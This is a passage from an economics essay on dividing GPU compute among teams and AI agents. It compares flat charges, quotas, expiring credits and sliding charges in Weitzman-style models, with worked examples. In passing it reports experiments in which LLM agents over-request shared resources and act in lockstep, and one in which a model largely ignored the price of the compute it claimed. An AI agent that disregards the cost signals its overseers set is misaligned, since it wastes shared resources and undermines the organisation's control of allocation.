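One divided by the bracket gives the *effective number* of independent units. Twenty units with a correlation of 0.3 swing about as much as three independent ones. The charge does better when the effective number is greater than d/b, which here is 3. A very large unit also lowers the effective number. If one unit accounts for half of the group's response to a price and 19 others share the rest, the effective number is 3.8, even with no correlation.

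Excess holding also depends on ρ. In the steep case, a single unit holds three times as much excess under the charge as under the quota. With 20 unrelated units, the quotas leave about 19,000 hours of excess in an average week, while the charge leaves under 3,000. If an allocator sees idle or half-useful compute scattered among many small teams, quotas are probably the cause.

### Busy at the same time

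The units in an organisation may be busy at the same time because of a shared deadline or the working day. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed two weeks of requests to an AI agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6 per cent of their daytime level. Tasks started by people followed office hours. Over a third of tasks started automatically, and these were spread more evenly over the day.

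Such a rhythm shouldn't count towards ρ, because the allocator can see it coming and set one charge for the day and a lower one for the night. Only the remaining surprises should count, so the estimate of ρ depends on how much the allocator can predict. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) makes a similar point about AI models that give suspiciously similar answers. Their apparent excess agreement can almost disappear when the analyst changes the assumption about how independent models would answer.

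AI units have a further reason to move together, since many of them may be copies of the same model. Given the same news about the cluster, the copies may all draw the same conclusion.

### Four agents and two places

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested whether AI agents can share a limited resource without talking to each other. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request a place, with only one or two available. An agent scored a point for requesting when there was room for everyone who asked, or for staying away when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents knew the capacity, the number of players and how many had made requests in the last five to ten rounds. Mori and Johnson ran the game 43 times, for 30 to 100 rounds each.

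With four agents and two places, the larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8 per cent. Agents flipping a coin would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent.

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads mainly to agents reasoning in the same way. The agents see the same short history, find the same pattern in it (the last two rounds were quiet, so the next one will be too) and all turn up at once. Mori and Johnson show that if the demands of each pair of agents have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for N independent agents. The bracket in Weitzman's formula represents the same effect.

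But correlation can't fully explain the larger models' overload. An overloaded round has at least three requests, so overload in 72.5 per cent of rounds means an average of at least 2.2 requests a round, for two places. These agents asked for too much on average, whether or not their requests were correlated. Independent agents that each made a request 74 per cent of the time would have produced the same overload rate.

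The measured correlations were also low. In runs with three agents that had the same personality prompt, the paper's index of diversity implies a typical correlation of 0.14 or less between two agents. The coin-flippers scored about 0.19 by chance. The prompts had a much larger effect. With three agents and one place, optimists overloaded the system in 89 per cent of rounds and cautious agents in 25 per cent. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs with large and small models differed in other ways, including personalities and how they added randomness. Their study is better evidence that agents request too much than that they request at the same time. The remedy for over-requesting is a higher charge or a firm quota rather than a new estimate of ρ.

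In a follow-up with seven very small models, Johnson (2026, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*) programmed some populations so that agents with similar dispositions formed groups. These populations usually split into two groups of three and one agent alone. Johnson estimates the variance of demand by adding the squares of the group sizes, which gives 19 for this split, compared with 49 if all seven agents move together and 7 if none do.

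By the same arithmetic, an organisation could gain from using several models. If the 20 units run on four models, five on each, and units with the same model always move together while different models are unrelated, the effective number is four. In the steep case, the charge then does better than the quotas by $10,000 a week. With three models of roughly equal weight the two rules tie, and with two the quotas do better by $20,000 a week.

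### How alike are the copies?

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, measured the correlation between the choices of copies of the same model. Eleven agents repeatedly chose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side won. The correlation was 0.16 to 0.25 among copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and about zero among copies of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If the needs of the 20 units in the example were as correlated as the Pro copies' choices, the charge would keep an advantage of between $5,500 and $16,000 in the steep case. However, each figure comes from only two or three runs, and choosing a side is very different from buying GPU-hours.

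*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests a setting closer to a real cluster. Nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to run it. One simulated server could take six jobs and another could take two. An official report still listed the larger server as down, but a shared record showed that it had just completed a job. When GPT-6.1 Sol played all nine agents, every agent chose the larger server, so three jobs failed while the smaller server went unused.

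Ezaki and colleagues then put a number in each agent's prompt, with no instruction on how to use it. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Sol's groups completed an average of 5.12 of eight possible jobs with a common number and 7.25 with different numbers. The share of requests that went to the larger server hardly changed, at 160 of 216 in one case and 158 in the other, but agents with different numbers no longer all made the same choice at the same time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved in the same way, from 5.50 jobs to 7.25. Claude Haiku 5.5 sent every request to the larger server whatever the numbers were.

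*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) offers an explanation for such behaviour. GPT-6 Sol compares the leading digits of an identifier with a threshold, so agents whose identifiers start with the same digits make the same decision. An allocator can easily reduce this correlation by giving each agent a different random number, at least if the model uses it. In tests by Chong and colleagues, private random numbers reduced the correlation among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six of them, but made almost no difference in groups with three.

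Rewarding agents for being different only partly stops them from making the same choice. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models open-ended prompts, such as "name a city", and rewarded them for giving a different answer from a copy of themselves. The copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for pairs of people. Pairing different models reduced agreement.

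### Shared needs and shared mistakes

These experiments mostly measure whether agents act alike, while ρ in the formula represents whether their work becomes valuable at the same time. The difference matters because a unit that responds to a need it has misjudged causes a loss with no benefit, and the loss is larger if all the units misjudge in the same direction.

Suppose each unit's estimate of η is typically wrong by $1, and the units trust their estimates. In the steep case, these errors cost $11,500 a week under the charge if they are unrelated across units and $40,000 if they are identical. They don't affect quotas that the allocator sets without asking the units. At ρ = 0.1, the charge leads by $23,000 before these errors, so it stays ahead if they are unrelated but not if they are identical.

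Models' mistakes seem to be strongly correlated, at least on factual questions. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of two copies of one model, and 0.40 between the errors of different models. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. With these correlations, the $1 errors would cost about $31,000 a week under the charge if all 20 units were copies of one model, and about $23,000 if every unit ran on a different model. The models were small (seven to nine billion parameters), and the questions were about popular misconceptions, which may make the errors more alike than errors about compute needs would be.

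Using different models may also help less as models improve. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remainder was more alike between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Averaging over even a large number of such models would remove only about half of the variance. If needs for compute behaved this way, the effective number would never be much above two, which isn't enough for the charge in the steep case.

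An allocator can estimate ρ from its own logs instead of relying on laboratory games. It can charge a constant price for some months, then compare the variance of total use with the sum of the units' separate variances. The ratio is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In the example, each unit's use has a standard deviation of 2 thousand hours. If the standard deviation of total use is 23 thousand hours, ρ is about 0.3. The allocator can't tell shared needs from shared mistakes using the logs, but it can measure how much total use varies, and that variation is what displaces other work.

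### When the charge is too low for the cluster

So far, the units could always buy as many hours as they wanted at the charge, but a cluster with a fixed number of chips can run out. Suppose it has 100 thousand GPU-hours a week for the 20 units, those hours have no other use, and 15 of the units have a strong week. At a charge of $5, the units together ask for 120 thousand hours. A charge of $6 would reduce demand to 100 thousand, but the allocator set the charge before it knew how many hours the units would want.

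The scheduling software then has to decide which units get less than they asked for, so the allocator ends up rationing compute without having planned to. If the software fills a random five-sixths of the requests in full and rejects the rest, the work is worth about $55,000 less than it would be at a charge of $6. If it instead gives every unit what it asks for up to a common limit of about 5,700 hours, the loss is only about $3,000. An allocator who expects to set the charge wrong sometimes should therefore pay attention to how the scheduler divides hours during a shortage. Weitzman notes that the time units spend waiting is a further loss.

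Copies of a model can make a queue worse by reacting to it in the same way. Ezaki and colleagues ran 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna with both servers working. The larger server could again take six jobs per round and the smaller one two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 first chose the larger server. The ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting then moved back. The agents finished their jobs sooner when they couldn't see the counts. Publicly displaying queue lengths may therefore slow users down if they are all the same model.

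The allocator can avoid shortages by charging more, but how much more depends on ρ. If the 20 units are unrelated, a charge of $5.90 keeps average demand two standard deviations below capacity and leaves about 18 thousand hours unused in an average week. If the units always move together, preventing shortages in strong weeks requires a charge of $7, which leaves an average of 40 thousand hours unused.

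### Charging some units and not others

Weitzman shows that if the units' needs are unrelated, the allocator can choose between a charge and a quota for each unit separately. The test is the same as for a single unit, with each unit's own slope in place of b. In the example, each small unit has a slope of 1, well above the opportunity cost's slope of 0.15, so each should pay the charge. Each adds $1,700 a week, so 20 units add the $34,000 shown in the table.

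Weitzman gives the example of a fishery that draws on a large lake and a small, prolific pond. The cost of catching another fish is nearly flat in the lake and rises steeply in the pond, so the best policy is a quota for the lake and a price for the pond. In a cluster, the lake might be a research team that gets a quota because it can always find another experiment worth almost as much as the last. The pond might be an agent that checks each day's software changes and pays for compute by the hour, since it has little use for more once it has finished.

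When needs are correlated, the choice between a charge and a quota for one unit depends on how many others face a charge, because the swings in their use add together. If 19 of the 20 units already face a charge, charging the last one too is worthwhile only if ρ is below 0.15. Above that, the best plan is to charge some units and give the rest quotas, even though the units are identical.

At a correlation of 0.3, charging all 20 units is about as good as giving all 20 a quota. Charging ten and giving the other ten a quota is better than either, by about $9,000 a week. At 0.9, the best number to charge is four, and the gain is less than $4,000. The charged units can adjust their use, which provides some of the benefit of flexibility, and the quotas keep total use from swinging too far. If the units aren't identical, the best ones to charge are those whose busy weeks are least correlated with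 everyone else's.

Charging some units while giving others quotas may be hard to defend to the people who run them. One team would pay for compute that another team with the same work gets for free. In weeks when the team with the quota needs less compute, it would also have a reason to run the paying team's jobs in its spare hours, in effect reselling part of its quota.

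## Budgets and credits: when a charge has force

All the results so far assume that a charge makes a unit give up something it values. A team with an ordinary budget does, because it could have spent the money on staff or software. A unit charged in credits, as some are at Google, may give up nothing it values. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023), which designs a credit scheme for sharing a resource over time, assumes that users place no value on the credits themselves, only on what they win with them.

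### Credits that buy only compute

Suppose the unit in the running example gets 500,000 credits every Monday. A GPU-hour costs 5 credits, and the credits can be spent only on compute and expire on Sunday. In a weak week the hundred-thousandth hour is worth only $3 to the unit's work, but the unit buys it anyway because it has no better use for the credits. In a strong week it would like more hours but has no credits left to buy them. It therefore uses 100,000 hours every week and loses the organisation $25,000, the same as under the quota.

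In general, a budget of m credits at a charge of p credits per hour is a quota of m/p hours. Doubling the charge halves the quota, and doubling the budget as well restores it. An organisation can therefore be running a quota even if it has a price list, invoices and monthly statements.

The equivalence fails only if the budget is so large that the unit runs out of useful work before it runs out of credits. With 1.2 million credits a week, the unit could buy every hour that was worth anything to it, and the organisation would lose $409,000 a week, the same as with no rule.

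*Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2026) explains why no cleverer auction solves this problem. If there is only one item and nobody pays anything real, everyone who wants the item prefers a better chance of getting it, whether they want it badly or only slightly, so their bids can't show how much they want it.

### What makes a unit save

One remedy is to let the same credits buy several things. *Allocation of Time-Sharing System Resources* (Saltzer, 1965) proposed this for a shared computer at MIT, where users had separate allotments for different kinds of computer time and for disk space. Saltzer argued that a user who exhausted one allotment would probably leave the others unused, and that users would pad their estimates for each. Under the proposal, one credit would buy a minute of computer time during office hours, two minutes at night, or a month's storage for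 two million bits on disk. A user would then give up two minutes at night for every minute used at midday.

How well credits work depends on whether a unit's needs for the things they buy rise and fall together. Suppose credits buy time on two clusters, each with the value and opportunity-cost curves of the running example, and the unit gets 1 million credits a week. If its work is strong on one cluster and weak on the other, it shifts credits until the last hour is worth the same on both, drawing 140 thousand hours on the first and 60 thousand on the second. It would draw the same amounts if it paid $5 an hour in money. If its work is strong on both or weak on both, it splits the credits evenly and draws 100 thousand hours on each, as it would under quotas.

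If the two kinds of work are unrelated, the average loss per cluster under credits is $17,000, halfway between $9,000 under the charge and $25,000 under the quota. With n unrelated resources, credits provide a fraction 1 − 1/n of the charge's $16,000 advantage over the quota.

Cai and colleagues describe the same limit in general terms. A buyer can use a fixed budget to show which goods it wants most, but the budget doesn't grow when the buyer's needs are unusually high. Credits can therefore serve steady needs well, but they serve rare emergencies badly. Cai and colleagues measure the steady part of a buyer's gain by drawing the gain twice at random and taking the average of the smaller draw. A buyer who gains $100 in one week out of a hundred, and nothing otherwise, gains $1 a week on average, but only one cent of that is steady.

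Making users queue or fill in forms reveals an emergency, because only those with urgent needs will put up with it, but it wastes their time. Cai and colleagues prove that the better of the two methods always achieves more than a quarter of the best possible result, counting wasted effort as a loss. The proof requires that extra items add less and less value, so it doesn't cover a training run that needs all its chips at once.

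Credits that last beyond the week also give the unit a reason to save, but that reason weakens as they near expiry. Suppose the unit gets 1 million credits to spend on one cluster over two weeks, and doesn't know in the first week what the second will be like. It draws 80 thousand hours if the first week is weak and 120 thousand if it is strong. Both amounts are within 5 thousand hours of its true need, so it loses only $1,000. In the second week it spends whatever is left, whether or not it has good work for the hours, and loses an average of $41,000. The average loss over the two weeks is $21,000 a week, not much better than under a quota.

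To save credits, a unit must also expect a later period in which it can use them. An agent that works on one task and then shuts down has no reason to leave credits unspent, so it makes more sense to give them to the team that directs it. Even long-lived agents may be too impatient to save, like the language models that drained their shared energy reserve.

With AI agents, the allocator has the more direct option of counting saved credits in the agent's score. If the score is the dollar value of the finished work minus one dollar per credit spent, the agent faces the full $5 charge even if its credits expire tonight. The nearest equivalent for a human team is to let it keep part of what it saves. But a score works only if the agent acts on it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 largely ignored the price of its claims when it had to write code.

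### More credits on request

These incentives don't last if a unit that runs out can simply ask for more. *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources* (Levinthal, 1974) describes this problem at ACME, an earlier Stanford computing service that allocated "funny money" to its users. Staff were reluctant to cut off users who had spent their allocations or whose expected grants had fallen through. The problem shrank when the funds came from the provost, partly because the provost was more remote from the users, but the service still had trouble collecting overdrafts. For the new SUMEX computer, Levinthal suggested ranking projects in priority classes instead of charging for computer time.

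A little leniency in replacing spent credits is enough to cancel the charge's advantage over the quota. Suppose the unit would otherwise treat a credit like a dollar, but expects a one-in-five chance that the allocator will replace any credit it spends. It then behaves like the unit that treats each dollar of the charge as 80 cents, and draws enough extra hours to cancel the whole advantage. The allocator could correct for this with a higher charge, but only if it knew in advance how lenient it would be.

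Generous budgets cause similar trouble in an auction. Chun, Buonadonna and colleagues (2005), in *Mirage*, warn that users who can easily get large amounts of currency will bid arbitrarily high every time. Their bids then carry no information, and users have to rely on social convention to decide who goes first.

### Rich units and poor units

Even under a firm budget, compute can go to the wrong units if credits are worth more to some units than to others. Let λ be what one more credit is worth to a unit, scaled so that the average across units is 1. A unit with plenty of credits for its needs has a low λ. If λ is 0.5, the unit treats a $5 charge as if it were $2.50, so it draws as much as a unit with a holding bias of $2.50.

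Three years after *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman examined this problem for consumers with unequal incomes. Weitzman's *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity* (1977) compares a market price with an equal ration for everyone. Each buyer has a need ε (epsilon), which averages zero across buyers, and demands

x = A − Bλp + ε.

B measures how strongly demand responds to the price. Supply is fixed at an average of x̄ per buyer. Weitzman defines each buyer's ideal allocation as x̄ + ε, the amount they would buy if everyone had the same income. He measures loss as the average squared distance from that ideal.

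An equal ration gives every buyer x̄. It misses the ideal by ε, so its loss is V[ε], the variance of need. The market price instead makes average demand equal supply, which means that A − Bp = x̄. Each buyer then gets

x̄ − B(λ − 1)p + ε.

This misses the ideal by B(λ − 1)p, and the average of its square is B²p²V[λ]. The advantage of prices, by this measure, is the ration's loss minus the price's loss:

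δ = V[ε] − B²p²V[λ].

Prices do better if buyers differ mostly in need, and rations do better if they differ mostly in wealth.

To apply this to compute, take many units like the one in the running example, half of them in a strong week and half in a weak one. They share a fixed supply that averages 100 thousand GPU-hours each, and a charge of $5 makes demand equal supply. B is 20, because a one-dollar change in the charge moves a unit's draw by 20 thousand hours. The $2 swing in η moves it by 40 thousand, so V[ε] is 1,600. This gives

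δ = 1,600 − 10,000 V[λ],

which is positive only while the standard deviation of λ is below 0.4. The table supposes that half the units are rich in credits and half are poor, in equal measure, and gives draws in thousands of GPU-hours.

| Standard deviation of λ | Rich unit, weak week | Poor unit, strong week | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 140 | 1,600 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 110 | 700 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
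| 0.5 | 110 | 90 | −900 |

At 0.5, a rich unit with little to do gets more compute than a poor unit with promising work. An equal ration of 100 thousand hours is better than this, even though it ignores need.

These figures are in squared thousands of hours, which are hard to interpret. Weitzman's 1974 draft of the paper measured benefits instead, weighted by λ so that a rich buyer's willingness to pay didn't count for more. The result is the same expression divided by 2B. By this measure, compared with equal rations, the charge in the compute example gains the organisation $17,500 per unit per week when the standard deviation of λ is 0.3 and loses it $22,500 when the standard deviation is 0.5.

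A shortage makes unequal wealth matter more, because a higher price multiplies differences in λ. If supply fell to 80 thousand hours per unit, the charge would have to rise to $6, and rations would do better than the charge once the standard deviation passed a third, down from 0.4.

An allocator can't observe λ, but Weitzman also gives a version of δ based on quantities it could observe. This version is twice the variance of demand among buyers of equal wealth, minus the variance among all buyers. An allocator could estimate both variances from usage logs by grouping units for which credits are about equally scarce. However, an allocator using this test would count any difference within a group as a difference in need, even if a holding bias caused it.

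Equal budgets don't make λ equal. If every unit gets 500,000 credits that expire on Sunday, 5 credits buy a last hour worth $7 in a strong week and $3 in a weak one. So λ is 1.4 for strong units and 0.6 for weak ones. Its standard deviation is exactly 0.4 and δ is zero, as it should be, since these credits are just equal rations. (Weitzman assumes that need and λ are unrelated, and here they are closely linked. The formula for δ still holds, because the price's miss depends only on λ, but the test based on usage logs would need a correction.)

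### How budgets drift apart

Some inequality in budgets is deliberate. Chun and colleagues describe Mirage, an auction for time on 148 wireless sensors at Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley. Most projects had a baseline of 1,000 credits, but two projects with local users had 2,000. An organisation might likewise give a team more credits because of its past success or its leader's seniority, but neither shows that the team's work this week is worth more.

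Balances also grow without anyone deciding they should. Mirage returned the credits it collected to all accounts in fixed proportions, so idle projects accumulated credits that active projects had spent. In its first four months, four of the 18 registered projects used over 75 per cent of the allocated time and seven used none. An idle project could later enter an auction with a large balance, regardless of how valuable its work was.

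Sah's *Queues, Rations, and Market* (1987) criticised Weitzman's model for leaving out what happens to the money buyers spend. Whoever receives it can buy more of the good and push up its price. An allocator that returns the money it collects in proportion to existing budgets keeps rich units rich. Returning it equally gradually narrows the gap between rich and poor units.

*The Price System vs. Rationing* (Rivera-Batiz, 1981) extends Weitzman's analysis to planners who mind shortfalls more than surpluses. For them, the choice between prices and rationing also depends on how skewed incomes are. An allocator should therefore distinguish between a few units holding far more credits than the rest and budgets that vary more generally across units, even if the variance of λ is the same in both cases.

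A larger budget does no harm if it matches a larger need. But to set budgets this way, the allocator has to know each unit's average need, and a charge was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

The single unit from earlier, whose opportunity cost rises slowly, eventually spends all its credits if they last long enough for strong and weak weeks to even out. Its budget then fixes its average draw, and it chooses only how to spread the hours over time. If the allocator overestimates the value of an hour to this unit by a dollar, it sets the charge at about $5.38 and provides enough credits for 112.5 thousand hours a week, when 100 thousand would be right. The mistake costs $6,250 a week, the same as under a quota. If the unit were paying real money, the high charge would lead it to cut its average draw to 92.5 thousand hours, and the same mistake would cost only $2,250 a week.

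So credits that carry over preserve the charge's $16,000 advantage when needs swing from week to week, but they do no better than a quota when the allocator misjudges average need.

### Resetting budgets

The allocator can reset budgets when they become too unequal, but expected resets weaken units' reason to save. If budgets reset every week, no unit has a reason to save, and the credits become a quota again. With a yearly reset, units have a reason to save for most of the year and then to spend everything in the last few weeks. A surprise reset doesn't affect saving that has already happened, but after the first one, units will expect another.

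Mirage used a gentler method, a "savings tax" that took a fixed percentage of any balance above a project's baseline and shared the proceeds among all accounts. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) explains that the tax was meant to stop idle users from holding large balances indefinitely. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* (AuYoung, Chun and colleagues, 2007) reports that a well-chosen savings tax reduces the disparities that arise when a few users do most of the computing.

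The tax also falls on units that are saving for good reasons. Suppose it takes 10 per cent of a unit's spare credits each week, and the unit is saving for a deadline four weeks away. About 66 of every 100 credits it sets aside will be left by then, so in a weak week it treats the $5 charge as about $3.28. It draws 94 thousand hours, compared with 60 thousand without the tax. Its true need is 75 thousand, so the tax replaces a shortfall of 15 thousand hours with an excess of 19 thousand.

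The allocator could let units exchange unspent credits for ordinary money at a fixed rate instead of taking credits away. A rich unit would then stop buying compute once another hour was worth less to it than the money it could get for the credits. This makes λ the same for all units that value money equally, however unequal their balances. But the credits then cost the organisation real money, and units have more reason to argue for large budgets.

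### Need and total value

Weitzman acknowledged that his criterion departs from standard economics. He had in mind goods such as medical care, legal aid and basic food, which a society may want to distribute by need regardless of what people would pay. His measure of loss therefore counts an hour too many or too few the same for every buyer. But an organisation dividing up compute usually cares about the total value of the work, and some units lose far more than others from the same shortfall.

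The two criteria agree in the example above because all the units have the same slope, but they can disagree when slopes differ. Suppose half the units have a slope of 0.05 and each needs exactly 100 thousand hours, while the others have a slope of 0.5 and need either 90 or 110 thousand. In both groups, λ is 0.8 for half the units and 1.2 for the rest. An equal ration of 100 thousand hours is exactly what the first group needs, but it is off by 10 thousand for the second. With a $5 charge, units in the first group draw 20 thousand hours too many or too few because their draws respond strongly to λ, while those in the second are off by only 2 thousand.

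Rations do much better than the charge by Weitzman's measure, with an average squared miss of 50 against 202. But the charge loses less money, an average of $5,500 per unit against $12,500 under rations. The ration's misses cost $25,000 for each unit in the second group, because those units' losses rise steeply with the size of a miss. The charge's misses cost $10,000 for each unit in the first group and $1,000 for each unit in the second.

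Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018), in *Redistribution through Markets*, found that if buyers are unequal enough, it can be best to hold the price down and ration the good, even though some of it then goes to people who value it less. This is because a dollar matters more to a poor buyer. An organisation has no such reason to favour a unit that is short of credits, unless the allocator caused the shortage by mistake.

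## Rules that combine prices and quantities

An allocator can avoid much of the loss under both rules by charging a higher rate as a unit draws more compute. Kaplow and Shavell (2002) raise this objection to Weitzman's comparison in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, which is about pollution. They point out that his case for quantities holds only if the government must tax all emissions at one fixed rate, when it could tax a firm's later emissions at a higher rate than its first ones.

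### A charge with two steps

In the running example, suppose the unit pays $4.25 for each of its first 100 thousand GPU-hours in a week and $5.75 for each hour after that. In a strong week the hundred-thousandth hour is worth $7, so the unit keeps buying at the higher rate and stops at 125 thousand. In a weak week it stops at 75 thousand, where the next hour is worth $4.25. Both amounts match its true need, so the organisation earns the full $425,000 a week, $9,000 more than under the $5 charge and $25,000 more than under the quota.

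Two steps are enough here because there are only two kinds of week. If η were +1, the true need would be 112.5 thousand hours, but the unit would draw only 105 thousand. Under the $5 charge it would draw 120 thousand, which is just as far off.

To be right for every value of η, the charge for the next hour has to equal the opportunity cost of that hour, 2 + 0.03q dollars. The unit then stops where

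10 + η − 0.05q = 2 + 0.03q,

which is the definition of its true need. Its bill for q thousand hours is 2q + 0.015q² thousand dollars, or about $484,000 in a strong week and $234,000 in a weak one.

To set this sliding charge, an allocator needs to know only its own curve, whereas to find the best quota or flat charge it must also know what the unit's needs are likely to be. Kaplow and Shavell show that an allocator unsure of its curve should use the expected curve, provided its errors are unrelated to the unit's needs. The unit then weighs the value of its work against the expected cost, just as a manager who knew everything the unit knows would.

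A quota is a schedule of charges with a price of zero up to the limit and an infinite price beyond it, so the best schedule can't do worse than the best quota.

A sliding charge also works fairly well when needs rise along with the cost of compute. In the earlier case where every hour costs 40 cents more in strong weeks and 40 cents less in weak ones, the quota and the flat charge each lose $16,000 a week, while the sliding charge loses $1,000. If the allocator knows that needs and costs rise together, it can remove the remaining loss by making the charge rise by five cents per thousand hours instead of three.

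Weitzman considered only flat prices, partly because they are simple to understand. Kaplow and Shavell reply that taxpayers already handle a rising income tax by looking up what they owe in a table. Software can read a table too, but an agent that ignores a flat price, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it had to write code, will probably also ignore one that varies with the quantity used.

### Large units, split units and biased units

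The details of billing matter more with a rising charge than with a flat one. Each higher rate has to apply only to additional hours, as with income-tax brackets. If the allocator applied the latest rate to all the unit's hours, each extra hour would raise the price of every earlier hour. The unit would use less compute to keep its bill down, drawing about 91 thousand hours in a strong week and 55 thousand in a weak one. The average loss would be about $32,000 a week, more than under the quota.

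A unit can also avoid the higher step by splitting into two accounts. It could then buy everything at $4.25 and would draw 155 thousand hours in a strong week. The organisation would lose $18,000 a week on average. A unit gains nothing by splitting under a flat charge, so an allocator who can't easily tell which agents belong together has a reason to keep the charge flat.

A holding bias still causes excess holding under a sliding charge. A unit that values each hour at h dollars more than it is worth to the organisation draws

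h/(b + d)

beyond its true need. For a bias of $1 this is 12.5 thousand GPU-hours, at a cost of $6,250 a week. The same bias adds 20 thousand hours and $16,000 under the flat charge, where the price doesn't rise as the unit draws more.

If the bias varies and the allocator can't see it, the sliding charge beats the quota as long as the bias varies less than the value of the work (τ below σ), whatever the slopes. The allocator can reduce the loss further by making the charge rise faster than the opportunity cost. With τ at $1 and σ at $2, the best charge rises by five cents per thousand hours and cuts the loss from $6,250 to $5,000 a week. The less the allocator can learn from a unit's demand about the value of its work, the steeper the best charge becomes, until it is in effect a quota.

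A hard limit guards against units that don't respond to prices. If the allocator adds a limit of 130,000 hours to the sliding charge, a unit that responds sensibly never reaches it. A unit that takes every useful hour regardless of price costs the organisation $61,000 a week with the limit and $409,000 without it.

### When everyone's use sets the cost

With several units on one cluster, the cost of an hour depends on their total use. Take the 20 small units again, with an opportunity cost that rises fast (d = 0.15). Suppose the allocator sets each unit's sliding charge as if every other unit will draw the same amount as that unit. In a week with ten strong and ten weak units, each strong unit would draw 5.5 thousand hours instead of the 7 thousand it needs, and each weak unit would draw 4.5 thousand instead of 3 thousand. The organisation would lose $22,500 that week.

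The charge should instead depend on total use and be the same for every unit. It would be $5 when total use is 100 thousand hours, and 15 cents more for each additional thousand. In the mixed week the charge stays at $5, and the hours go where they are most useful. If all 20 units have a strong week, the charge rises to $6.50 and total use stops at 110 thousand hours, which is the right amount.

Kaplow and Shavell explain that when a tax rate depends on total emissions, firms have difficulty responding to it because none of them knows the total when deciding how much to emit. If the government adds up emissions at the end of a week, firms learn the rate only afterward. Kaplow and Shavell still expect such a tax to keep its general advantage in practice.

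The allocator of a cluster has better information, because the scheduler records total use continuously, and it can post a new charge every hour. But if it sets the charge equal to the latest cost each time, the errors will grow, as they did with weekly revisions. It should move the charge only part of the way. If all the units are strong, the latest cost is $11, and moving the charge a quarter of the way there from $5 gives $6.50, the correct figure. Repeated moves of any fraction below a half will also bring the charge to $6.50 eventually.

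An hourly charge is less useful to a unit that has to reserve chips for three days, because the unit must guess the charge on the third day. Copies of one model may also all react to a new price in the same way, as the copies of GPT-6 Luna did when they could see the length of each queue.

### The cautious case for a ceiling

Kaplow and Shavell judge a schedule by its average result. The regulator in Kang's analysis judges by the worst case and sets a fixed quantity, even though it is free to use any schedule. The single-industry version described earlier is in an appendix to a paper about many users.

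In the main model, users differ in how much they want a good and in how much harm each unit of their consumption does to others. The regulator knows how strongly people want the good and knows the average harm, but not whether the keenest users do more or less harm per unit than the rest. It may set any payment schedule that is the same for everyone and depends only on a user's own consumption. It judges each schedule by how it performs under the worst pattern of harm that fits what it knows.

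To apply this to compute, suppose half the units on a cluster are strong and half are weak, with the value curves of the running example. An hour costs the organisation $5 on average, but the allocator can't tell whose hours cost the most. Costs vary because one unit's jobs may fit into gaps that nobody else could use, while another's may break up a block of nodes that a training run needs.

| | Gain per unit with a $5 charge | Gain per unit with a ceiling of 100 thousand hours |
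|---|---|---|
| Every unit's hours cost $5 | $290,000 | $250,000 |
| Strong units' hours cost $10, weak units' cost nothing | $90,000 | $250,000 |
| Weak units' hours cost $10, strong units' cost nothing | $490,000 | $250,000 |

Under the ceiling, every unit uses 100,000 hours, so it doesn't matter whose hours cost the most. Under the charge, strong units use 140,000 hours, and the organisation does badly if their hours are the expensive ones.

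Kang proves that no schedule offers a better guarantee than a ceiling. Under any schedule, units with stronger needs draw at least as much as the others, so in the worst case all the harm comes from the heaviest users. The total harm is then the average harm per hour times the largest amount anyone draws, and the regulator can reduce it only by lowering that amount. A charge on hours below the ceiling would make lighter users give up worthwhile work without improving the worst case, so those hours should carry no extra charge.

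A uniform charge becomes best again if the regulator knows that heavy users tend to do less harm per hour. The worst remaining possibility is then that harm and use are unrelated, so the charge should equal the average harm, which guarantees $290,000 in the example. If heavy users tend to do more harm per hour, the ceiling remains best.

In the version with one industry, Kang sets the fixed quantity where the average marginal cost equals the average marginal benefit, as Weitzman does. Caution therefore makes the regulator choose a quantity instead of a price, but it doesn't make the quantity stricter.

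How far this supports quotas for compute depends on how much the allocator knows. Kang also considers a regulator who knows upper and lower limits on the effect of each unit of a good consumed. The good in that case benefits others, so the best policy is a subsidy with two rates. For a harmful activity, the same algebra gives a charge with two rates. If every AI unit's hours cost between $4 and $6 each, the flat $5 charge and the ceiling each guarantee $250,000 per AI unit. A charge of $4 for the first 100,000 hours and $6 after that guarantees $260,000.

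In a pool of interchangeable chips, an hour costs the organisation the same no matter who uses it, so the ordinary charge is best. The case for a ceiling is stronger where chips differ or where some jobs break up large blocks of nodes. Even there, the allocator can use the scheduler's records to see which jobs delayed others.

### Caution that favours neither rule

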